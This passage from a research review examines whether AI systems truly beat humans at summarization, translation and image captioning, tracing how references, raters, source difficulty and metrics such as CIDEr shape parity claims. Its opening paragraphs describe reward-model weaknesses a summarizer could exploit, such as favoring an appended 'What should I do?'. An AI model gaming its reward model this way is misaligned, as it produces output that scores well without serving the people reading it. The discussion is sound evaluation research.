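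Tests of the reward models suggest weaknesses that a summarizer could exploit. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The researchers also took references from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters aren't asking for advice, and added the stock phrase "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time. Most of its training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice, so it had probably learned to favor the question.

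The models that beat the references had drifted much less from their starting points than the over-trained models. On the researchers' measure, the 6.7-billion-parameter model had moved 14 units, while one of the over-trained models had moved 250. People also judged the final comparisons, so the 70% win rate doesn't depend on trusting the reward model.

### Why the result on news was weaker

The researchers then tested their Reddit models, without further training, on news articles from CNN/DM, a standard collection from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The models' summaries were only about half as long as the references, so a direct comparison would have been hard to interpret. Labelers instead rated each summary from 1 to 7.

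| Summary | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit model (6.7 billion parameters) | 175 | 5.25 |
| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a language model trained on the references | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The Reddit model lost to the references, at least partly because it had learned to write short summaries. Among its own summaries, those that were 100 characters longer were rated 0.87 points higher on average. If ratings kept rising at that rate up to the references' length, the model would score about 6.5, well above the references' score. This is a guess, because hardly any of its summaries came close to that length.

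More surprisingly, labelers rated the references lower than the first three sentences of the article, which a program can copy. After a correction for length, the references still scored slightly lower, 5.54 to 5.68. The researchers checked 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which labelers had preferred the copied sentences by at least 3 points. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article.

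This is because CNN/DM's references are the bullet-point "highlights" that news sites printed with their articles. Journalists often wrote them for readers who had already seen the headline, but the dataset omits the headline. The Reddit model's weaker result on news therefore doesn't show that the human-written references were better there. T5 beat the same references at the same length after being trained to imitate them.

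### References that nobody wrote as summaries

Other researchers found the same weakness. *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020) reports a test in which crowd workers scored summaries of 50 CNN/DM articles on a scale of 1 to 4. They gave the references 2.68 for relevance and 3.05 for readability. BART, a model trained on such references, got 3.12 and 3.39. One reference starts with "Mother-of-two, 34, snapped up to front Dafiti's AW15 campaign" and never names the woman, the fashion model Alessandra Ambrosio. Readers of the page would presumably have known who she was from the headline.

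XSum, a collection of BBC articles, has a different problem. Its builders used each article's first sentence as the reference and the rest as the source. Journalists often state facts in the first sentence that they don't repeat, so a model trained on XSum learns to supply details that aren't in the source.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers rate the references from both collections and summaries by many models. Faithfulness is the share of summaries the workers considered consistent with the article, and relevance is rated from 1 to 5.

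| | CNN/DM: faithfulness | CNN/DM: relevance | XSum: faithfulness | XSum: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.84 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus, trained on the references | 0.97 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, not trained on them | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.28 |

Instruct Davinci was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The workers apparently read the XSum articles with the first sentences removed, so a true first sentence could fail if the rest of the article didn't support it. The 0.37 for XSum therefore doesn't mean that BBC journalists got most of their first sentences wrong.

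Models also imitate the flaws in such references. When the researchers showed Instruct Davinci five XSum references as examples before asking for a summary, its faithfulness score dropped from 0.97 to 0.77.

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) describe another effect of XSum in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. They gave complete BBC articles to an XSum-trained version of BRIO, then one of the best summarizers. For around 30% of the articles, it wrote something of very low quality, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus", because it had learned to reconstruct a first sentence that had been removed, and these articles still had theirs. The researchers replaced these outputs before asking people to judge the summaries.

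Their crowd workers then read 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022 and chose among summaries by GPT-3, BRIO and T0, the last two both trained on standard summarization datasets. The workers overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries, although GPT-3 scored about 7 ROUGE-L points lower than the older models on the standard benchmarks. Until then, researchers had treated a gap that size as reliable evidence that the lower-scoring system was worse.

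*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* cites an experiment by Goyal and colleagues among studies that favor models over human-written references, but the experiment included no human summaries. It showed instead that models trained on these references lost to one that had learned from instructions.

### Paying people to write summaries

A fairer test needs human summaries written by people who know what the judges want. Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers after a trial round and paid them $4 per article. The writers summarized 100 articles from CNN/DM and XSum in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. Instruct Davinci kept exceeding its length limits, so the researchers asked it for 25 words to get summaries of about 50.

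Crowd workers rated the freelancers' summaries far above the old references. The freelancers' summaries scored 0.93 for faithfulness and 4.26 for relevance, compared with 0.64 and 3.45 for the references and 0.98 and 4.40 for Instruct Davinci. Six other judges, one of whom had also written summaries, compared the freelancers' summaries directly with the model's and liked both equally overall. They found the freelancers' summaries more informative about half the time (51.1%).

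The judges split evenly overall, but some consistently favored the model and others the writers. The styles were easy to tell apart. Instruct Davinci copied unbroken stretches averaging 12.1 words from the article, compared with 2.1 for the freelancers. The judge who had also written summaries paraphrased heavily in them, yet chose the model's in 57% of cases.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues did something similar for the Reddit task in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). They hired experienced annotators to write an ideal summary of each post in at most 48 tokens. Evaluators preferred these to the posters' own summaries 72% of the time, almost exactly the win rate of OpenAI's larger model. That model had therefore beaten Reddit users by about as much as the paid annotators did.

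The two figures come from different judges, so they may match partly by chance, but a direct comparison supports the same conclusion. Scheurer and colleagues' best system, built from a much larger version of GPT-3, won 50.8% of its comparisons with the new human summaries. For every post, the annotator who wrote the human summary also compared two model summaries and criticized a third, and could have improved their own summary by borrowing good ideas from them.

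Repeated editing by other people can also close the gap between a model's summary and one written by a single person. *Beyond Transcripts* (2026) compares model summaries of conversational speech with human summaries that other people edited over several rounds. The best models' summaries were more informative than the human first drafts and the versions edited once. Gemini's were the most informative, but their lead over the human summaries was no longer significant after three rounds of editing by people who listened to the audio, or five by people who read a transcript.

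### The claim that summarization is almost dead

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) made the strongest claim for the models in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on summarizing single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogues and program code, and on summarizing English news in Chinese. Each of the five tasks had 50 new items, which the models couldn't have seen in training. Two graduate students per task compared all the summaries in pairs and preferred the models' summaries to the human ones in every task. The researchers concluded that most conventional work on summarization was no longer necessary.

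The new items rule out memorized answers, but they don't fix the references. For news and dialogue, the researchers deliberately followed the methods behind the older collections, including CNN/DM. The "human" Chinese summaries were English references from a news site, run through Google Translate and corrected by a student.

They also counted sentences with factual errors in the human summaries and GPT-4's. They split the errors into statements that conflict with the source and information that the source doesn't contain. The table gives their totals, with the number of conflicts calculated from the percentages they report.

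| Task | GPT-4: all errors | GPT-4: conflicts with source | Human: all errors | Human: conflicts with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Groups of news articles | 5 | 3 | 62 | 17 |
| English news in Chinese | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Dialogues | 5 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Program code | 9 | 6 | 46 | 5 |
| **Total** | **43** | **26** | **151** | **44** |

The human summaries have 3.5 times as many total errors, but only 1.7 times as many conflicts with the source. For code, almost all of the human "errors" are additions. An addition may be invented or something true that the writer knew from elsewhere. GPT-4 still leads on groups of news articles and on dialogues when only conflicts count, so the references there were worse even without penalizing outside knowledge.

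### The 2026 re-examination

In June 2026, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* reported the opposite result with much stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its sources are much harder to summarize than a news article: Chinese web novels, research papers, sets of news articles about the same event, recorded conference talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. The human references include editors' summaries of novels, news articles about research papers and the EU's official summaries of its laws.

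To qualify as raters, candidates scored 20 examples that experts had already scored, and only 167 of 787 came close enough to the experts' scores. For each of 1,820 documents, three of these raters saw the source and six unlabeled summaries, five written by models and one by a person. They didn't know that a person had written any of them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six overall.

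The human summaries ranked above each model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They led on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 points. The models did better on coherence, where GPT and Claude led by 0.13 to 0.25 points, and conciseness was mostly even. Length can't explain the human lead in informativeness, because the human summaries were shorter than the models'.

Different prompts didn't change the outcome either. When the researchers had models list the main claims and their evidence before writing, the human win rate on informativeness fell from 71% to 66%. When models revised their own drafts, it was 69%.

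Published references may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also commissioned 120 new summaries. The writers got the same instructions as the models, had up to two hours per text, and weren't allowed to use AI. With these summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five collections. On research papers, for example, the lead in informativeness rose from 0.34 to 0.43 points.

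This is good evidence that the human lead doesn't depend on a particular set of references. However, the new writers had to meet the same qualification criteria as the raters, so the two groups may have shared ideas about what belongs in a summary. Some of the novels may also run to more than 100,000 characters, and crowd workers seem unlikely to have read all of that closely enough to judge faithfulness.

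### Which differences explain the conflict

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Human summaries | Sources | Judges | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Posters' own | Reddit posts | Trained labelers | Model |
| Scheurer and colleagues | By paid annotators | Reddit posts | Hired evaluators | Even |
| Pu and colleagues | Mostly adapted from existing text | News, dialogues, code | Two students per task | Models |
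| Zhang and colleagues | By paid freelancers | Single news articles | Six freelancers | Even |
| *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* | Published, then newly written | Mostly long documents | Screened crowd workers | Human |

Poor references explain much of the difference between the models' early wins and the ties. The news study offers the cleanest comparison because it used articles from the same collections. Instruct Davinci far outscored the old references but only matched the freelancers' summaries. On Reddit, a similar lead disappeared when paid writers wrote the human summaries, though the model and the judges had also changed.

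But better references can't fully explain why people won in 2026. The freelancers who tied with Instruct Davinci were good writers with clear instructions, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than Instruct Davinci. If only the quality of the human writing and the age of the models had changed, the newer models should have done better against competent writers than Instruct Davinci did.

The 2026 researchers suggest that earlier judges, who gave only an overall verdict, overlooked missing content when the prose was fluent. Their own data count against this as the main explanation, because their raters also ranked the summaries overall, without having to separate content from style, and still favored the human ones, with win rates of 66% to 90%. Earlier results don't fit it well either. The freelance study asked about informativeness separately and found a tie, and OpenAI's Reddit model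 improved most over the imitation models in how much of the post it covered.

How researchers count factual errors can change whether people or models score higher. When the 2026 researchers checked claims against the source alone, without web pages, human summaries of research papers scored lower than every model's, with 0.689 of their claims supported compared with 0.724 to 0.752 for the models. The human writers had added background that the papers didn't contain, and their score recovered when the researchers included web pages. On the other four collections, people stayed ahead by about 0.06 under the same source-only rule. The stricter rule therefore explains some of the errors that Pu and colleagues found in human summaries, but it doesn't reverse the 2026 result.

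Source length is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's Reddit posts had at most 512 tokens, and articles in the standard news collections average between about 430 and 760 words. Journalists put the main points first, which is why copying the first three sentences worked so well. A summary of a novel or a research paper has to combine material from many places. The 2026 study divided its research papers into three groups by length. Human summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 points on the shortest papers and 0.54 on the longest. Models led slightly in coherence on the shortest papers, but humans led on the longest. Even the shortest group consists of research papers, so the human lead in informativeness might disappear on a text the length of a news article.

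The choice of judges is the hardest difference to rule out. Screening raters against experts probably removes careless ones, but it also removes careful people whose taste differs from the experts'. In the freelance study, individual taste decided which side a judge favored, so such a screen could have turned that tie into a win for either side. None of these studies had the same judges rate summaries of both short and long sources. Someone could do this cheaply by giving the freelancers' news summaries, and new ones by current models, to raters who pass the 2026 test.

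## Does the machine's lead in translation survive stricter tests?

The record is longer in translation, where researchers have been testing claims of *human parity* since 2018. A system reaches human parity if a test finds no significant difference in quality between its translations and human ones. Several groups have re-tested such claims by showing the same translations to new raters. Because the translations are the same, any change in the result must come from something about the test.

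### Microsoft's parity claim

The best-known claim came from Microsoft, in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018). The system combined several models, each of which proposed eight translations of a sentence, and a program picked the most promising one. Bilingual crowd workers then saw one Chinese sentence at a time from WMT's 2017 news test, with one English translation, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately it conveyed the meaning. They also rated three human versions.

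| Translation | Average score | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's best combined system | 69.0 | 1 |
| New human translation, from scratch | 68.5 | 1 |
| Google's translation, corrected by people | 67.3 | 2 |
| Best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | 3 |
| WMT's official human reference | 62.1 | 3 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 | 4 |

Microsoft claimed parity with the new human translation. If the researchers had used only WMT's reference, they could have claimed a lead of almost seven points, as large as their lead over the previous year's best system. They ordered new translations because they knew WMT's reference contained errors.

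A small test can miss a real difference between two translations, so finding no significant difference doesn't prove that they are equally good. Suppose a human translation is truly 2 points better and single-sentence scores have a standard deviation of 25. With 100 independent ratings per side, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $25\sqrt{2/100} \approx 3.5$ points, and a standard test would detect the human lead only about 9% of the time. With 1,800 ratings per side, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, and the test would detect the lead about two-thirds of the time. Microsoft collected at least 1,827 ratings per translation and repeated the evaluation on other samples, so its claim didn't rest on a small test.

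The researchers also cautioned that parity applied to one particular set of human translations and might not extend to other languages or kinds of text. They wrote that it didn't mean the system was better than people or free of errors.

### Two re-tests of the same translations

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that judging sentences one at a time hid the machine's mistakes. They asked professional translators, with 13.7 years of experience on average, to choose between the output of Microsoft's best system and the new human translation. The translators judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. One group saw the Chinese source and judged meaning, while the other saw only the English and judged how well it read. The table shows how often they preferred each translation, leaving out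 ties.

| Judged on | Text shown | Preferred human | Preferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning | Whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| English only | Single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| English only | Whole articles | 99 | 44 |

When raters judged meaning, the machine's small lead on single sentences could easily have been chance, but the human lead on whole articles was statistically significant. One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". It translated every sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name consistent. A rater who saw only one of those sentences might not have noticed a problem.

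The counts make the evidence look a bit stronger than it is. Four translators judged the same 50 or so articles, but the significance test treats every verdict as independent. The translators who saw only the English preferred the human version even for single sentences. This surprised the researchers, because fluency was supposed to be the machine's strength. The researchers suggest that the other group, mostly native Chinese speakers, may have been more tolerant of English that followed the Chinese closely.

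*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) identifies another problem. Half of the 2,001 "Chinese" sentences came from English news articles that WMT had translated into Chinese. Microsoft's system and the human translator then translated them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the half originally written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary, with a 13% higher ratio of different words to total words.

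Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of each sentence. They could also see the source sentences before and after it. Toral and colleagues turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, which estimates the strength of contestants from their wins and losses.

| Source text and judges | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
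|---|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all judges | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Originally Chinese, all judges | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, other bilinguals | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The professional translators saw a much larger difference than the other bilinguals did, and they agreed with each other more (0.25 against 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With only five judges, some of this could be due to differences between individuals.

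Toral and colleagues also reanalyzed Microsoft's ratings. On text originally written in Chinese, the crowd workers scored the human translation about 5 points higher than the machine's on a 100-point scale. This difference was borderline in an analysis of all the sentences (p = 0.06) and significant in an analysis of the Chinese originals alone. It disappeared in the overall average because the machine did better on the other half of the text. The reanalysis is probably the strongest evidence against the parity claim, because it needed neither new raters nor whole articles.

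The human translations of the other half weren't very good, though. WMT's Chinese versions of the English articles were often clumsy, and the translations back into English had mistakes, such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture". A loft that "gets a cozy makeover" in the original became "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design". Toral and colleagues suspect an inexperienced translator or a badly corrected machine translation. So the machine may have caught up with the human translator on those texts partly because the source was simple and partly because the human translation was weak.

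### The claims of 2019 and 2020

The WMT 2019 results suggested that machine translation was "super-human" from English into German, and on a par with human translation from German into English and from English into Russian. Toral re-tested all three claims in 2020, with more of the surrounding text and more skilled raters. The English–German system matched the human translation but did not beat it, and the other two claims failed. As described earlier, the German–English tie disappeared once professional translators judged the translations against the source.

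Freitag, Foster and colleagues also had professional translators mark errors in ten of the top WMT 2020 entries for English–German and for Chinese–English, including the human translations. The resulting MQM scores put the human translations clearly ahead of the machine ones in both language pairs, a clearer lead than WMT's original ratings had shown. The researchers counted this as further evidence against human–machine parity.

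The stricter tests described so far mostly favored human translators. Raters with more context and skill found machine errors that earlier raters had missed. But the systems tested all predate the large language models that now lead the rankings.

### The human reference in WMT since 2022

WMT continued to have experts rate translations in some language pairs with MQM, usually including the human reference. Kim and colleagues collected the results for 2022 to 2024. Where two places are listed, WMT had two references.

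| Year | Language pair | Reference's place | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
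| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

The lack of first places in 2024 isn't enough to measure a trend, because there are so few language pairs and only English–German appears in all three years. The English–German result does fit a downward trend, falling from first place in 2022 and 2023 to sixth at best in 2024.

The error rates are a poor guide to how references compare with machines. The 2022 English–Chinese reference had errors in 86% of its segments and still came first, while the 2024 Spanish one had the fewest errors and came eighth. The rate depends on how many people look for errors, and three raters annotated each English–Chinese segment. It also depends on segment length. If each sentence has a 20% chance of containing an error, a five-sentence paragraph has a $1-0.8^5 = 67\%$ chance of containing at least one. WMT's English–German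 segments were paragraphs in 2023, which may explain part of the rise from 30% to 59%.

Human translators look better in WMT's main ranking for 2024, which used ESA. Human references reached the winning cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs. These included both German references and the Spanish one, which MQM raters had placed sixth, ninth and eighth. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a winning cluster can contain many entries that the test can't separate. But a reader who sees only that a reference was "in the winning cluster" could easily think it had won.

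For English–Russian, the winner changed when different people marked errors in the same translations. Popov and colleagues calculated MQM-style scores (lower is better) from three sets of annotations. The human reference came first with WMT's own annotations, at 0.99. Claude 3.5 came first when new raters repeated ESA, at 7.56, and a system from the company Dubformer came first under the researchers' own, slower protocol, at 8.21. The new raters evidently marked many more errors, and this time the slower, more careful protocol did not favor the human translation. Popov and colleagues report that machine systems now surpass the reference in accuracy, an area in which they had made major progress only recently.

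### Choosing harder texts

By 2025, WMT's organizers thought that their texts had become too easy to separate good systems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a method called *difficulty sampling*. A language model reads only the source text and predicts how good a translation of it will be, having learned from earlier texts whose translations people had rated. For a document with paragraphs $x_1$ to $x_n$ and predicted quality $\hat q$, the organizers used the average

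$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat q(x_i)$$

and kept the documents where it was lowest. They then read the chosen texts and removed any that were hard only because they were garbled.

They applied this method to news, social media and speech, but didn't have enough texts for the other genres. For English news, they started with opinion pieces, because these use more complex language than plain reporting. For the human evaluation, they kept the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most from each other.

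The 2025 evaluation also met most of the demands that Toral and colleagues made in 2018. All the texts were originally written in the source language, professional translators did most of the rating, and they saw passages in context. Agencies produced the reference translations. If the machine's lead came only from lax testing, it should have disappeared in this evaluation.

The machine's lead did not survive stricter tests. A human reference reached the winning cluster in 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one. The table shows the 13 pairs that WMT rated with ESA, which scores translations from 0 to 100. A range of places means that the test couldn't separate the reference from those ranked near it.

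| Language pair | Human reference | Best system | Reference's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 |
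| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |

In the two pairs rated with MQM, the reference came first alone for Japanese–Chinese and shared first place with two systems for English–Korean.

Some of these results are shaky. A single annotator rated all of English–Czech, and another rated all of Czech–German, so one person's taste could have decided where those references ranked. In English–Maasai, raters gave almost everything a score below 10, including the human translation, and their scores barely correlated (0.17). That comparison probably reflects the raters or the instructions more than the translations. English–Chinese had 39 annotators, so each person's taste mattered less, but their agreement was also low (0.23).

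The winning-cluster counts for 2024 and 2025 aren't directly comparable either, because the language pairs changed, but six pairs with English as the source appear in both years. In 2024, the references for Czech, Icelandic, Japanese and Russian were in the winning cluster, and those for Chinese and Ukrainian were not. In 2025, only the Icelandic and Japanese references were still in it. So the references did worse against the machines even with the same languages and harder texts.

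One reason is that the systems had improved. Another is that hard texts are hard for people too. Kocmi and colleagues say good references were especially hard to get in 2025 because they had chosen such difficult sources. Two model judges gave the Russian reference the lowest average score of the 13 they checked, and human raters also placed it well below the best systems. Still, difficulty sampling should have favored people if anything, since the model that picked the texts presumably learned mostly from ratings of machine translations.

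The best systems scored highest on fiction, though one might expect people to have the greatest advantage there. For translations from English, the fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organizers hadn't selected for difficulty. They also point out that a rater who counts errors may give a high score to a translation that is technically correct but loses the author's voice. Keen readers mostly preferred the published human translations of recent novels to AI translations.

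### How averaging changes the 2026 result

WMT's 2026 test seems to have been harder again. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model, calls an extended version of the 2024 test "significantly easier" than the 2026 one and mostly "solved" by the best systems.

WMT's ratings for 2026 seem to reverse the trend of the previous two years. In Kanojia and colleagues' analysis of 16 language pairs, human translation from scratch came first among 44 entries, while post-edited translation came eighth or second, depending on which average is used.

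If document $d$ has $n_d$ segments with scores $s_{d,i}$, and there are $D$ documents, the two averages are

$$\frac{\sum_d \sum_i s_{d,i}}{\sum_d n_d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_i s_{d,i}$$

Averaging scores by segment gives every segment equal weight, while averaging by document gives every document equal weight. Suppose a test has three documents: a software document with 30 segments and two spoken clips with one segment each. A system scores 90 on every software segment and 60 on each clip, while a person scores 80 on everything. The system wins 88 to 80 by segment, but the person wins 80 to 70 by document.

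The 2026 test had this kind of imbalance. In the data that Kanojia and colleagues could use to assess their own entry, speech made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Their entry consisted of pseudo-references, which a program picked from the outputs of seven models. They compared it with each kind of human translation on the same segments.

| | Speech | Other texts | All segments |
|---|---|---|---|
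| Human, from scratch | 83.4 | 83.8 | 83.7 |
| Pseudo-references, same segments | 69.2 | 80.2 | 78.0 |
| Human, post-edited | 83.4 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| Pseudo-references, same segments | 63.9 | 77.5 | 74.7 |

The post-edited translations did better on speech than on other texts, while the machine output did much worse. Counting by document gives speech more weight, which moves post-editing up the ranking. Other systems probably had similar trouble. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, averaged 74.7 on documents with video or screenshots and 88.6 on text-only documents.

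Both averages are valid. Someone who wants to know how a system will do on a typical video clip or article should average by document, while someone who pays for translation by the word will probably care more about the average by segment. WMT's organizers didn't say in their release which average the official ranking uses.

First place among 44 is limited evidence because only six of the 16 language pairs had any human translations: English into German, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese; Czech into German; and Chinese into Japanese. Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese were among the languages in which people also beat every system in 2025. Most of the pairs in which the 2025 references did badly had no human translation in 2026, so an overall ranking can't show whether people would have done better in them.

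WMT also had raters score different systems on different segments, so a human translation rated mostly on easy segments, or by lenient raters, would get too high an average. The comparisons with the pseudo-references avoid this problem because both sides have the same segments. Human translations from scratch scored 5.7 points above the pseudo-references by segment and 11.3 by document. In the six pairs with human translations, a group of six strong systems averaged between 5 and 6 points above the pseudo-references by segment and about 9 by document. The two comparisons don't use exactly the same segments, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the best systems and the translators were nearly level by segment, with a small human lead by document.

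### Difficult texts or weak translators?

One reading of this history is that machines match people on easy sentences but fall behind when the test is harder, either because the text is difficult or because raters look at more of it. The 2018 re-tests support this reading well, because the two translations stayed the same while the test changed. People did better when raters saw whole articles, and when the source was originally written in Chinese instead of translated from English.

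The 2026 results for speech also seem to support it, but some of the human lead there may come from having a better source rather than from translating better. Systems often work from a faulty automatic transcript, while raters judge the result against the video. A translator who watches the video can correct the transcript first, as the translators from Czech did in 2025.

The other reading is that parity depends on who the translator was. With the same sentences and raters, Microsoft's system would have tied with one human translation and beaten another by seven points. In WMT's 2023 Chinese–English test, the official reference came 12th of 16, but a new professional translation scored slightly better than the best system. In English–German that year, the reference ranked first, but a new professional translation of the same texts was worse than GPT-4's.

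The 2025 results also fit this reading better. All the pairs translated from English used the same source texts, but the human reference ranked first in Icelandic and between 11th and 13th in Chinese, so the difficulty of the source alone can't explain the range. Each pair had its own sponsor, and several agencies did the translating, so the quality of the references probably varied a lot. The language matters too. Systems are weaker in Icelandic than in Chinese, and some lost in Egyptian Arabic because they wrote in the wrong dialect. But many systems translate well into Japanese, and the human reference still beat all of them there.

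The two readings seem to apply to different periods. Test design explains most of what happened to the claims of 2018 and 2019, when the machines made errors that a better test could expose. Since 2023, the quality of the human translation has probably mattered more. The machine's lead in several large languages has survived professional raters, original sources and harder texts, but only against the kind of translation that WMT buys. Kocmi and colleagues note that these references don't necessarily get the checking that a sworn translation or a published book would. The results therefore show that the best systems often beat ordinary agency work, but they don't show whether those systems beat a good translator who has time to revise.

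To separate the two explanations, researchers could take a set of easy texts and a set of hard ones and have each text translated by an agency at normal rates, by two experts who revise each other's work, and by the best current systems. If the experts beat the systems on both sets and the agency does so on neither, the choice of translator explains the difference. If the experts win only on the hard texts, difficulty matters even when the translator is good.

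## What does it mean for a caption to score above the human ones?

Captioning programs began to outscore people on automatic metrics around 2015, when judges still clearly preferred the human captions. Early claims of parity in captioning relied on these metrics, whereas those in translation at least relied on human ratings. The main captioning metric was CIDEr, which compares a caption with several that people wrote for the same image.

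### How CIDEr measures agreement

*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) aims to measure how closely a caption matches what most people would write about an image. It distinguishes this from quality, noting that the captions people like best are often not the most typical.

Like BLEU, CIDEr works with runs of one to four words. Each run in a caption gets a weight, which is its share of all the runs of that length in the caption, multiplied by

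$$\log\frac{\text{number of images in the collection}}{\text{number of images whose references contain the run}}$$

In a collection of 1,000 images, a word found in the references for 500 of them gets a factor of $\log 2 \approx 0.7$, and a word found in the references for only 10 gets $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Matching "eagle" therefore counts for much more than matching "standing". If $g(c)$ is the list of weights for a caption $c$, and $s_1$ to $s_m$ are the references, the score for one run length is

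$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g(c)\cdot g(s_j)}{\lVert g(c)\rVert\,\lVert g(s_j)\rVert}$$

Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if two captions contain the same runs in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. CIDEr is the average of these terms over the four run lengths.

To test CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues showed people a human caption of an image and asked which of two other captions was more similar to it, then repeated this with many other human captions of the same image. With 48 references per photograph, CIDEr gave the higher score to the caption people favored in 84% of the pairs, but in only 72% when both candidates were correct human captions.

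### Why a person's caption is not the ceiling

People notice different things in the same photograph. For one of the photographs, someone wrote "A cow is standing in a field." Another person mentioned the cow's horns and the long hair covering its face, and a third wrote "This horned creature is getting his picture taken." The third caption is fine, but it would get a low CIDEr score because it shares almost no wording with the others.

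Suppose everyone who describes the cow writes the same core, "a cow in a field", and adds one detail that nobody else mentions. If the core and the detail carry equal weight, the similarity between any two people's captions is

$$\frac{1\cdot 1}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2}=0.5$$

A program that writes only the core and leaves out everything else has a similarity of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ to every human caption, which is enough to outscore every person. More generally, if people's captions have an average similarity of $s$ to each other, and there are many references, the highest possible score is about $\sqrt{s}$. This is higher than $s$ unless everyone writes the same thing.

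There is a real example with a single yes-or-no choice. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *NOBODY Was There*, counted how often captions mention a person when the image doesn't show one. Human captions did so 12.5% of the time. A program that never mentions people would therefore make the same choice as a randomly picked human caption 87.5% of the time, while people agreed with each other only 82.8% of the time. So the program would agree with people better than people do, without looking at the image. (It would do terribly on images with people in them.)

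Captioning models are well placed to find the consensus, because they learn from hundreds of thousands of captions and usually write something close to the most probable one. This removes scattered mistakes, but also good observations that only one writer in ten would make.

### The first scores above the human ones

COCO, long the standard captioning benchmark, contains photographs of everyday scenes, each with five or more human captions. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng et al., 2014) describes a system that detects which of the 1,000 most common caption words fit an image and composes many likely sentences from them. It then picks one using a formula that the researchers tuned to raise BLEU. Each step favors the consensus among human captions.

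On COCO's official test, the system equaled or beat the human captions on 12 of 14 scores. The exceptions were the two METEOR scores, which also give credit for synonyms.

| | System, 5 references | People, 5 references | System, 40 references | People, 40 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.912 | 0.854 | 0.925 | 0.910 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.291 | 0.217 | 0.567 | 0.471 |
| METEOR | 0.247 | 0.252 | 0.331 | 0.335 |

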